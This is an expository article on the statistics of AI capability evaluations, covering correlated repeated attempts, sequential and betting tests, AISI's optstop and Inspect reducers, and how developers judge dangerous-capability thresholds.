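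The full model predicted held-out results better than the simpler model on all 12 of the paper's accuracy measures. A second new model without the correlation parameter ρ also beat the simpler model on all 12, so the result isn't evidence for ρ in particular. The measures assess only the predicted chance of success on a single run, so they don't test whether the model correctly describes the agreement between runs.

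To use such a model in a sequential test, the evaluator would take the difficulties and ρ from the fit and compute the beta-binomial ratio at the two abilities on either side of the bar. For a task that no reference system has attempted, the evaluator would also have to average over its unknown difficulty. Several such tasks from one family would then provide less evidence than the same number from different families.

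### Testlet models

Educational researchers developed a similar correction for testlets, the groups of questions about shared material described earlier. A testlet model adds an effect for each combination of person and testlet:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + γ.

A student who knows a lot about whales might have a positive γ for every question about a passage on whales. Across people, γ has mean zero, and its variance measures how strongly questions in the same testlet depend on one another.

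Repeated attempts fit this framework if each item is treated as a testlet and each attempt as one of its questions. For an item at the bar, a γ with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces a ρ of about 0.05. The main difference from the beta-binomial model is that γ usually follows a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, whereas the beta-binomial model varies the probability itself. A normal γ moves the average success rate from the curve's value towards 50%, and the likelihood requires numerical integration. The beta-binomial model keeps the average on the curve and needs only the ratio derived above.

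Tasks that share material don't always have correlated results. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* use only 11 game worlds, yet success rates on tasks in the same world were no more alike than those on tasks in different worlds. Repeated attempts at one task, however, have far more in common than different tasks set in the same world.

Full testlet models were slow to fit. Li (2009) therefore proposed, in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, fitting an ordinary model and then using a ratio of variances to correct its overstated precision. Bock, Brennan and Muraki had suggested the same correction in 2002 for several ratings of one piece of work, which closely resemble repeated attempts at one item.

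Li's method is the testlet counterpart of dividing the sum by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In simulations, it brought the understated errors to about the right size across testlets of various lengths and strengths of dependence. The simulations measured the precision of ability estimates, so they don't establish the error rates of a sequential test that uses the correction.

Some sequential tests already use testlets as their unit. In *Adaptive mastery testing using the Rasch model and Bayesian sequential decision theory*, Glas and Vos (1998) combined item response theory with rules that weigh the losses from testing and from wrong decisions. They simulated tests that used earlier responses to choose the next item or testlet. Vos and Glas developed the approach for pass-fail decisions with testlets in *Testlet-Based Adaptive Mastery Testing*.

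After each testlet, the test in Glas's *Adaptive Mastery Testing Using a Multidimensional IRT Model* compares the loss from continuing with the expected loss from a wrong classification, and stops when the loss from continuing is greater. An evaluator could apply the same rule after each item's m attempts, using a likelihood that allows for correlation between the attempts. The evaluator would then set losses for false passes and false fails instead of Wald's fixed error rates.

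### When the assumed correlation is too low

The evaluator has to set ρ before the beta-binomial test starts, using an estimate from earlier models. A new model may have a different ρ.

The counts in *CWE-bench* suggest that ρ can differ even between agents of similar ability. Each agent attempted 250 tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% of attempts and had both passes and failures on 44 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% and had both on 66. These counts imply a total correlation of 0.74 to 0.81 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.60 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are ranges because the number of tasks with exactly two passes is unknown, and they exclude sampling error.

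Both agents had nearly the same ability and attempted the same tasks, so difficulty should account for a similar share of the correlation in each. If that share were 0.4, the residual correlation would be at least 0.57 for GPT-6 Astra and at most 0.50 for Claude Opus 5.5. A shared ρ, as in Nguyen and Fithian's model, would understate the correlation for GPT-6 Astra and overstate it for Claude Opus 5.5.

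Suppose an evaluator assumes ρ = 0.16 in the worked example, but the new model's true value is 0.5. Five passes in five attempts then add 1.56 to the sum. After two such items the sum is 3.13, and the model passes. With the correct ρ, the sum would be only 1.77 and the test would continue. In the next table, the evaluator again checks the sum after each item.

| Assumed ρ (true value 0.5) | Five passes in five add | Fully passed items needed | False-pass rate |
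|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binomial count) | 2.50 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.16 | 1.56 | 2 | about 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 4 | at most 5% |

A correction that is too small still removes much of the excess error, but the error rate remains far above the nominal 5%. By symmetry, a strong model wrongly fails at the same rates.

Assuming too high a value of ρ mainly makes the test longer. If the evaluator assumes ρ = 0.5 but the attempts are independent, the test takes about 20 items, or 100 attempts, on average, while the binomial count would need about 22 attempts. When ρ varies across the reference models, an evaluator who wants to protect the error rates should therefore choose a value near the top of the range.

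The new model's results can show that the assumed value of ρ is wrong. With five attempts per item, the weak model should get the same result on all five for 22% of items if ρ is 0.16, and for 52% if ρ is 0.5. But the test that assumes 0.16 stops after about seven items on average, too few to distinguish these shares reliably. The evaluator could require a minimum number of items before a verdict, or use a Bayesian model that treats ρ as unknown and updates its estimate during the test.

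The assumed beta distribution can also be wrong, which matters if the evaluator makes more than two attempts per item. An evaluator who can't justify either the distribution or a value of ρ can make one attempt per item instead. In the worked example, this takes 22 items on average rather than 15.

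## Stopping rules and the number of attempts per item

A test based on a beta-binomial likelihood keeps the false-pass rate within its limit only if the assumed correlation between attempts at the same item is about right. Betting tests rely only on the model's average success rate, and the evaluator can stop them at any time and still keep the false-pass rate within its limit.

### Betting against the bar

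Let q be the success rate at the bar. Imagine a gambler who believes that the model is above it. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each result Y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each result multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(Y − q),

where λ is the size of the bet. With q = 0.5 and λ = 1, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a fail halves it. The evaluator passes the model once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-pass rate of 5%. The size of the bet can change during the test, as long as the gambler sets it before seeing the result. It must lie between 0 and 1/q, so that the wealth can't become negative.

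The guarantee requires that, for a model at or below the bar, the expected next result is at most q given everything that has happened so far. The expected multiplier is then at most 1, so the expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when the test stops. Such a model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, because a higher chance would put its expected wealth above 1 if the test stopped on reaching 20. This bound is called Ville's inequality.

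For single attempts, the bet can reproduce the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. The weak model in the worked example has a success rate of 0.3775. With q set to that rate and λ = 1.04, each pass multiplies the wealth by e^0.5 and each fail divides it by e^0.5, so a pass verdict again takes six more passes than fails.

A second gambler, whose multiplier is 1 + λ(q − Y), can bet that the model is below the bar and produce a fail verdict. If the items run out before either gambler reaches the limit, the evaluator can report that there is no verdict, and neither error rate rises. By contrast, an evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, gets a false positive about 14% of the time.

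Evaluators can also run a betting test against every possible success rate at once and keep the rates that no test has rejected. These rates form a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true rate throughout the test with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance.

### One bet per item

Repeated attempts at an item violate the condition on the next result. Suppose the bar is a 50% pass rate, and a model meets it exactly by always passing half of all items and always failing the rest. Its first attempt at a randomly drawn item has an expected result of 0.5, but after a pass, the expected result of the next attempt at that item is 1.

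With λ = 1, ten bets on one item turn a wealth of 1 into 57.7 if the model always passes the item and into 0.001 if it always fails. The expected wealth is therefore about 29 instead of 1. The wealth exceeds 20 on the eighth pass, so the test passes this model on the first item half the time. Weaker correlation also violates the condition. In the earlier example with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected wealth after ten bets on one item is 3.1.

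Betting once per item restores the guarantee. The evaluator draws a new item at random, makes m attempts, and bets on their average score, which replaces Y in the formula. Given the past, the expected average score is the model's success rate over the whole domain, however strongly the attempts are correlated. For the model that always passes or always fails a given item, the wealth after one item is 1.5 or 0.5, and its expected value is 1.

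The correlation still affects how long the test takes. In the worked example with five attempts per item and ρ = 0.5, the gambler's log wealth for the strong model grows 1.59 times as fast per item as with single attempts, using the best fixed bet. The beta-binomial ratio raises this to 1.70 times, but only if the evaluator knows ρ and the shape of the distribution. The betting test requires neither, but gathers about 6% less evidence per item.

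The number of attempts at an item must not depend on that item's own results. Suppose an evaluator allows a second attempt only after a fail and then averages the two results. A model that passes 37.75% of attempts on every item would have an expected score of 49.5%. The evaluator may still use the results on earlier items to choose m and λ for the next one.

The items must also be random draws from the domain the verdict covers. In a calibrated test, the evaluator can instead replace q with each item's value on the curve at the lower ability. A weak model must then do no better than the curve on average, given its results on earlier items.

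### Sequential tests of language models

A test can safely repeat an item if the item is selected at random. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) construct confidence sequences for a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions. They draw each question from the whole list with known probabilities and give more weight to results on questions that were less likely to be drawn. The expected weighted result therefore equals the model's average accuracy on the list, even if the question has appeared before.

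The probabilities are based on predictions from earlier models' results. The confidence sequence contains the true accuracy at all times with probability at least 1 − α, even if these predictions are wrong. This guarantee covers only the questions on the list.

Hsu and Shekhar simulated lists of 500 questions and counted how many draws it took to narrow the range to a width of 5 to 15 percentage points. No way of choosing questions was best in every simulation. Drawing all questions with equal probability was often competitive, so they report no general saving in draws. The simulations also checked only a grid of 200 or 400 possible accuracies, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut doesn't always preserve the guarantee.

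Selecting questions with equal probability works well partly because a question with a low chance of selection limits the bets. Its result gets a large weight, so one surprising result could make the wealth negative unless every bet is small. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) designed SOLD around this limit in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. SOLD tests whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, worsened it, or left it within a chosen tolerance.

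SOLD reduces the number of human labels needed, not the number of model runs, because both versions of the model have already answered every prompt. A language model judge has also predicted which answers are right. SOLD draws prompts at random, with replacement, for a person to check, and reuses the stored label if a prompt comes up again. The probability of a wrong decision is at most α, no matter when labelling stops.

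If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly, a design that minimizes the variance of the estimate rarely selects that prompt. But the judge could be wrong, so the method has to keep its bets small. SOLD therefore selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true outcome could fall below the prediction.

In simulations, the variance-minimizing design needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average, while uniform sampling with the same judge needed 1.16 times as many. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, these figures were 9.5 and 1.36. No method made a wrong decision in the 28,800 runs on real data. However, the decisions are about the recorded answers, so if the new version had been lucky in its single attempt at each prompt, the luck would register as an improvement under SOLD.

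*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The evaluator checks the results after each batch, using a stricter significance threshold than a single test would use, to keep the overall error rate at α. The method requires a number of checks fixed in advance, independent observations and an approximately normal test statistic.

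Arviv and colleagues sampled examples in batches of 100 from the results of 206 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each example had one result per model. Stopping once the 95% interval was within 2.5 points on either side of the estimate reduced the number of examples needed by 80%. Entering repeated attempts as extra examples would violate the assumption that examples are independent.

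Their results also show how a threshold can reduce testing. When every model's score had to be precise to within 2 points, the evaluation used half of the examples. When it also discarded models that scored below 60 points, it used 30%, because it no longer needed precise scores for models that were clearly too weak.

### How optstop decides when to stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released optstop, a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives cost as the main motive, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. The tool doesn't require a calibrated item bank.

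*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, which applies stopping rules at two levels. It stops repeating an item when the credible interval for the item's success rate is narrow enough. The default is a 97% credible interval, a range that has a 97% probability of containing the rate according to the statistical model. It also stops testing a whole group of items, typically one model's attempts at one benchmark, when the interval for their average success rate is narrow enough. Testing at either level can also stop when more data barely narrows the interval. If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its full planned length.

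The usual threshold is an interval width of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is strict for a single item. By the paper's formula, the interval is still about 0.25 wide after ten passes in ten attempts, and narrowing it to 0.05 takes nearly 60 consecutive passes.

For pass-fail results, the grouping level uses a hierarchical model. The log-odds of success on item i are

μ + σz_i,

where μ is the typical level for the group, σ measures how much the items differ, and z_i follows a standard normal distribution. Given its success probability, an item's number of passes is binomial. The data determine μ and σ along with the individual probabilities, so an item with few attempts borrows information from the others. Ten passes on one item mainly raise the estimate for that item, whereas a pooled analysis would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence about the group.

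optstop has a safeguard for rare successes, because an early stop could miss them. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. It also requires the width to have levelled off more completely before it stops for that reason.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass-fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats each, or about 2,000 trials. The evaluations ran in full while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, and optstop's estimates differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

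Much of this saving comes from comparing optstop with a design that attempts each item ten times. Attempting each of the 200 items once would have removed 90% of the trials by itself. The three settings with continuous scores stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before the model had tried every item once. Two of the pass-fail settings stopped after 318 and 815 trials, or about 1.6 and 4.1 attempts per item. AISI notes that an evaluation planned with fewer trials may save less.

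The main test never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. A separate simulation used a true rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But that simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, and the default limit is 1%, so the default settings might still allow the early stop at 2.7%.

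### Why a precise estimate is not a verdict

optstop controls the width of an interval, not the false-pass rate at a bar. Pilditch makes this distinction and recommends precision-based stopping for describing performance rather than for choosing between hypotheses. An evaluator who wants a verdict may be tempted to let optstop finish and then pass the model if its estimate is above the bar.

If the 97% interval is 5 points wide when testing stops, the standard error is about 1.15 points. A model 1 point below the bar then passes 19% of the time, and one 2 points below passes 4% of the time. The rule also makes some tests longer than necessary. If a model's success rate is 90% and the bar is 50%, an interval 5 points wide requires about 680 independent results, whereas the betting test with λ = 1 needs about 11 on average.

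The interval is also too narrow for a verdict about a domain. optstop calculates the average success probability of the items it has tested, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether those items represent the domain.

One of the paper's simulations reveals the difference. Pilditch drew each item's success probability from a beta distribution, simulated ten attempts per item, and checked whether 94% intervals contained the distribution's mean. Only about 80% did, except at extreme success rates, where coverage was lower. The paper attributes the shortfall partly to finite samples and partly to the indirect way of estimating the mean. But the intervals' target can explain nearly all of it. For m attempts per item, the variance of the estimate is

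(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)

times as large for new items as for the tested ones. In the simulation, ρ was 1/11 and m was 10, so this factor is 2. A 94% interval for the tested items should then contain the domain's average 82% of the time.

With ten attempts per item and a total correlation of 0.5, the factor is 11, so the interval would need to be 3.3 times as wide. A model 5 points below the bar would pass about 10% of the time, even though the reported interval extends only 2.5 points on either side of the estimate.

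Bayesian updating doesn't remove the need for a stopping rule that controls false passes. Under the stopping rule principle, which Pilditch cites, Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever rule ended the data collection. But if an evaluator with an ordinary smooth prior and unlimited items keeps testing until the probability that the model is above the bar reaches 95%, a model exactly at the bar will eventually pass. The evaluator can avoid this by using a confidence sequence and continuing until the whole range is on one side of the bar.

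### What repeated runs gained on LeetCode

The programming study by Zhou and colleagues provides the most detailed measurements of how much repeated attempts help. Sixteen models attempted each of 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 runs. LeetCode's official judge marked the programs. The summary figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings.

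The median total correlation was 0.744 with the detailed prompt. Correlation this high makes pooled intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed list. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, compared with about 95% for intervals made by resampling whole problems. With these wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking could not be told apart.

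If an evaluation has n problems and m runs of each, the variance of the average score for new problems is

(Var(p) + W/m) / n,

where Var(p) is the variance of the success probability across problems and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of one problem. More runs reduce only the second term. Unlimited runs reduce the total variance by a factor of 1 + W/Var(p), which equals 1/ρ, the upper limit on the effective number of attempts.

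For the median model, this factor was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. The factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, and at the highest value the interval would narrow by 23%. Results with the minimal prompt were similar, with a median factor of 1.29.

These figures come from one benchmark at temperature 0.3. Repeated attempts would help more on a benchmark with many problems that a model solves about half the time, and probably at a higher temperature. Part of the variation between runs may also come from the judge, because some programs failed by exceeding its time limit and its timing can vary between submissions of the same code.

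### When to repeat an item and when to add one

New items reduce both parts of the variance, so they are better than repeats unless they cost much more. Let C be the cost of obtaining an item, such as writing and checking it, divided by the cost of one attempt. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues find the number of runs that minimizes the variance. In terms of the correlation, their formula is

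best m = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ).

The formula gives the m that minimizes the product of the variance per item, Var(p) + W/m, and the cost per item, C + m. At the study's median correlation of 0.744, the best m is 0.59√C. Five runs per problem would be best if obtaining a problem cost about 73 times as much as a run.

The number of attempts has to be a whole number, which gives a simple rule. Going from m attempts per item to m + 1 is worthwhile if

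C > m(m + 1)ρ/(1 − ρ).

The table shows the minimum ratio of the cost of a new item to the cost of an attempt that makes a further attempt at each item worthwhile.

| Correlation ρ | Second attempt | Third attempt | Fifth attempt | Tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.744 | 5.8 | 17 | 58 | 262 |

Zhou and colleagues state that repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run. At that cost ratio, however, their formula gives an optimum of exactly one run per problem. With the same ratio of variances, a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 7 times as much as a run.

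The same rule applies approximately to a sequential test. If the two abilities on either side of the bar are close together, the evidence from an item is roughly proportional to its effective number of attempts, so minimizing the cost per unit of evidence gives the same formula. The formula should use the total correlation for an uncalibrated test of a domain and the residual correlation for a calibrated test. In a calibrated test, the cost of a new item also includes running the reference models on it.

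If the bank still has unused calibrated items, C is close to zero and one attempt per item is best. An evaluator might hold some items back, for example to keep them out of future training data, and could set C higher to account for this.

Suppose instead that a new agent task costs $500 to write and check, and each attempt costs $10, so C is 50. The best number of attempts is seven if the correlation is 0.5 and four if it is 0.744. Choosing slightly too many attempts adds little to the cost, because the variance changes slowly near the best value.

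Repetition can also help when the evaluator has no more items to add. Suppose the bank has only 50 items, but the test needs about 87 on average, as in the worked example with the narrower indifference zone. If the residual correlation is 0.16, three attempts at each item give as much information as about 114 independent results, which is enough for most runs to reach a verdict. If the correlation is 0.9, even unlimited attempts give only as much as 56, so the evaluator needs more items or a wider indifference zone.

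The allocation formula is for verdicts about a domain and doesn't apply to a verdict about one particular task or a fixed list.

Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation from a pilot with two or three runs per problem. In their data, pilots on half of the problems estimated the total correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Much of that error came from the choice of problems, since using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08. For a calibrated test, the pilot should use calibrated items.

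## How evaluators count attempts when they judge a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has promised to take extra precautions, usually because a model at that level could help people do serious harm. Developers decide whether a new model has reached a threshold by weighing test scores and other evidence, such as trials with human experts. Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and AISI are not known to use a formal sequential classification test to decide this.

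### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes two thresholds for biology and chemistry. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both thresholds in words, not as a success rate over a number of attempts. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its June card had called the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

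The coding benchmark scores in Anthropic's June card are averages over five trials unless noted otherwise, according to Digital Applied (2026). Such an average describes typical performance well enough, but a model that solves a task only once in twenty attempts on average will fail all five trials 77% of the time.

A score within the range for a threshold doesn't by itself establish that a model has crossed it. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. More attempts would have made the score more precise but wouldn't have resolved either problem.

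One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical and is reached if its models double the speed of its AI research and development. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the estimate gave 2 or more. Mowshowitz objects that these figures can't rule out a doubling. The objection is sound if the developer wants at most a 5% chance of missing a real doubling, since the interval's upper limit would then have to be below 2. Anthropic also pointed to limitations of the model, which Mowshowitz thought would be easy to overcome.

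The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. The policy applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. It based its determination on the models it expected to build, so testing the current model could not settle the question, however many attempts that model was given.

Anthropic has also judged models by comparing them with ones it had already assessed. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the research threshold, partly because the model's abilities in that area were comparable to those of Mythos 5. This saves testing, but small gains can add up. If a developer treats any model within 0.25 units of the last one as equivalent, ability can rise by a full unit in four releases. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Anthropic describing each model's alignment risks as changes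 from the previous assessment. Mowshowitz also asks what biology results would have triggered CB-2, which the developer would have to specify before the first item in a sequential test.

### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The definition, which OpenAI repeated in an update before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, doesn't specify how many attempts a model gets or how often it has to succeed.

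In August 2026, OpenAI said that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the model had reached it. The August position resembles the region between Wald's two limits, but those limits are fixed in advance, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports two kinds of result for the same model. For groups of shorter challenges, it gives average success rates. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51%. For longer scenarios, it also reports whether the model solved any that earlier OpenAI models had not, and the model solved one such scenario.

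Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold also refers to hardened targets. The two assessments may have used different targets, tools or numbers of attempts, and a threshold defined only in words does not specify any of these.

### AISI's five runs per task and the effect of budgets

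*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a recent AISI paper, gives enough detail to show how attempts count towards a score. It tested six models on five benchmarks of 12 to 100 tasks, covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and ran every model five times per task in each of two conditions. It also reanalysed two earlier sets of cybersecurity tests with five runs per task. The main score was the average over runs, which the paper plots against the number of tokens used without setting a pass-fail threshold.

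A run could contain up to 999 submitted answers. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A run with feedback therefore received full credit if any answer was fully correct, and scores were averaged across the five runs. This average estimates the chance that one long session succeeds, which suits a threshold concerning a persistent user. The knowledge benchmark excluded multiple-choice questions, where a model with feedback could try every option.

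AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that fixed token budgets can understate what agents can do. Each run on its five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual amount. For about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. With a budget below 30 million, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

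More attempts can't make up for a per-attempt token budget that is too small. If a task needs 30 million tokens and each attempt may use only 10 million, the success probability is zero and so is pass@k for every k. A run of failures therefore puts an upper bound on the success probability only for attempts with that budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into several shorter runs helped most on plain question-answering and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment.

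The token budget can determine whether a model passes a capability threshold. AISI estimated how long humans need for cybersecurity tasks that leading models complete with 80% probability. The estimate was about 2 hours when the models had 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours when they had 50 million. If the threshold were 8 hours, the models would fail with the smaller budget and pass with the larger one. On the medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

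The budget must also stay fixed in a calibrated sequential test. It cuts off the longest tasks first, so changing it alters the difficulty of some items much more than others. Evaluators who changed it would have to rerun the reference models with the new budget.

METR (2026) says that reports of most evaluations typically compare scores at a fixed expenditure. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is developing a way to find the smallest informative budget by checking whether a larger one still lets models solve harder tasks. This would be a rule for when to stop increasing the budget, whereas optstop stops when an estimate is precise enough.

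Five runs per task don't give a precise score if there are few tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), 95% intervals for 30 tasks with five trials each were 25 to 30 percentage points wide because they included uncertainty about which tasks were in the test. Evaluators couldn't reliably tell whether a model that scored 60% on such a test was above a 50% threshold. Few attempts also make it hard to estimate consistency over many attempts. With ten trials per task, the obvious estimate of the chance that all 60 attempts would succeed was off by 12 percentage points on average. Fitting a statistical model to all the tasks together reduced this error to 5 points.

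### How Inspect combines repeated attempts

In Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, each repeat of an item is an epoch, and the rule for combining repeats is a reducer. Inspect reduces the attempts at each item to one score and then averages over items, according to AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. The default reducer is the mean. Others, listed in AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, include the majority result, the best result, pass@k, success in all k attempts, and success in at least k attempts. An evaluator can request several at once.

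Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of six items and the bar is a score of 50%.

| Item | Passes in five attempts | Mean | Majority | pass@5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **53%** | **33%** | **83%** | **33%** |
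| **Verdict at 50%** | | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Pass** | **Fail** |

The same 30 results pass under two reducers (rules for combining repeated attempts into one score) and fail under two others. The evaluator therefore has to choose the reducer before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward would mean choosing the verdict.

With an even number of attempts, passes and fails can tie. Inspect's majority option leaves an item unscored if no result occurs in more than half of the attempts. If the model made only four attempts per item, and items C, D and E each had two passes and two fails, only A, B and F would have a score. Inspect skips unscored items, so the majority score would be two out of three, or 67%, and the model would pass.

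The number of attempts can also affect the score. Users can change the number of epochs (attempts per item) while keeping the task's reducer, which combines the results into one score. If the reducer takes the best result, an item with a 10% success probability scores 41% on average with five attempts and 65% with ten. Under pass@5, the item scores 41% on average in both cases because the estimator corrects for the extra attempts.

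By default, Inspect's standard error treats each item as one observation, which is right for a verdict about a domain. In the example, this standard error is about 16 percentage points. If the evaluator turns reducers off, a simple standard error treats all 30 attempts as separate observations and falls to about 9 points, although the model has attempted no new items. Inspect also offers clustered standard errors, which account for related results within a group.

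The lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used evaluation tool, has a different default. It keeps only the first repeat of each item unless the user chooses the mean or pass@k. This wastes the extra attempts but avoids counting them as new items.

### Official guidance on repeated runs

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and AI 800-3, which covers the statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2 as preliminary.

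According to NIST's *New Report*, AI 800-3 distinguishes a fixed benchmark from the wider population of similar questions, as Zhou and colleagues do. A common method estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this method is valid for the wider population, where more runs per question can make the estimate more precise, but that it overstates uncertainty for the fixed benchmark.

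NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. In its example, a group of language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. Results on the table questions varied less between runs but more between questions, so repeating a table question adds less information about the wider population of questions.

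In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from ten members including the US, the UK and the European Union, issued joint guidance titled *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to run several trials per item, balance the number of trials against the budget, and record that number. Evaluators should also use a power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, and state how they combined the trials, since pass@k, the majority and the mean measure different things. The guidance does not recommend a particular number of trials. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding from a score whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

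The Network's advice on improving prompts and settings also matters for pass-fail tests. Evaluators should make such changes on one set of items and report results on another. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 items with any of ten prompts. If the results are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 58%. An evaluator who reported that score against a 55% threshold would usually pass a model whose true success rate is 5 points too low.

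### Which attempts should count towards the bar

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using the mean to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The worst case is a model's most capable attempt if the danger is that it can help with an attack, but its least capable attempt if the danger is that people rely on it for something important.

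AISI's argument for large budgets concerns the first kind of risk, because a low score may mean only that the test stopped too soon. Princeton researchers who commented on the draft of AI 800-2 are more concerned with the second. They argue that accuracy isn't enough and that reliability should be a main objective of evaluation. Their evidence, which they describe as preliminary, comes from over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models.

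A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at every task could be well above a capability threshold for misuse and far below one for dependable work.

If a single success counts as a pass, any model with some chance of success will eventually pass given enough attempts. A misuse threshold therefore needs a limit on attempts, and a spending limit may be more realistic than a fixed number. With $1,000 and attempts that cost $10 each, a user can make 100 independent attempts, which turns a 1% chance per attempt into a 63% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $1 per attempt, that chance rises above 99.9% even though the model hasn't improved.

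An evaluator can also guard against missing a dangerous ability by allowing fewer false fails than false passes. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example accepts a 10% chance of a false pass but only a 1% chance of a false fail, with one attempt per item. The evaluator then concludes that the ability is present once passes outnumber fails by five, but absent only once fails outnumber passes by nine. The actual error rates are 8.1% for false passes and 1.0% for false fails. The test takes about 20 items on average for the strong model and 32 for the weak one, compared with 22 for both under equal error rates. For a test of dependable performance, where wrongly approving a weak model is the worse mistake, the evaluator would reverse the two limits.
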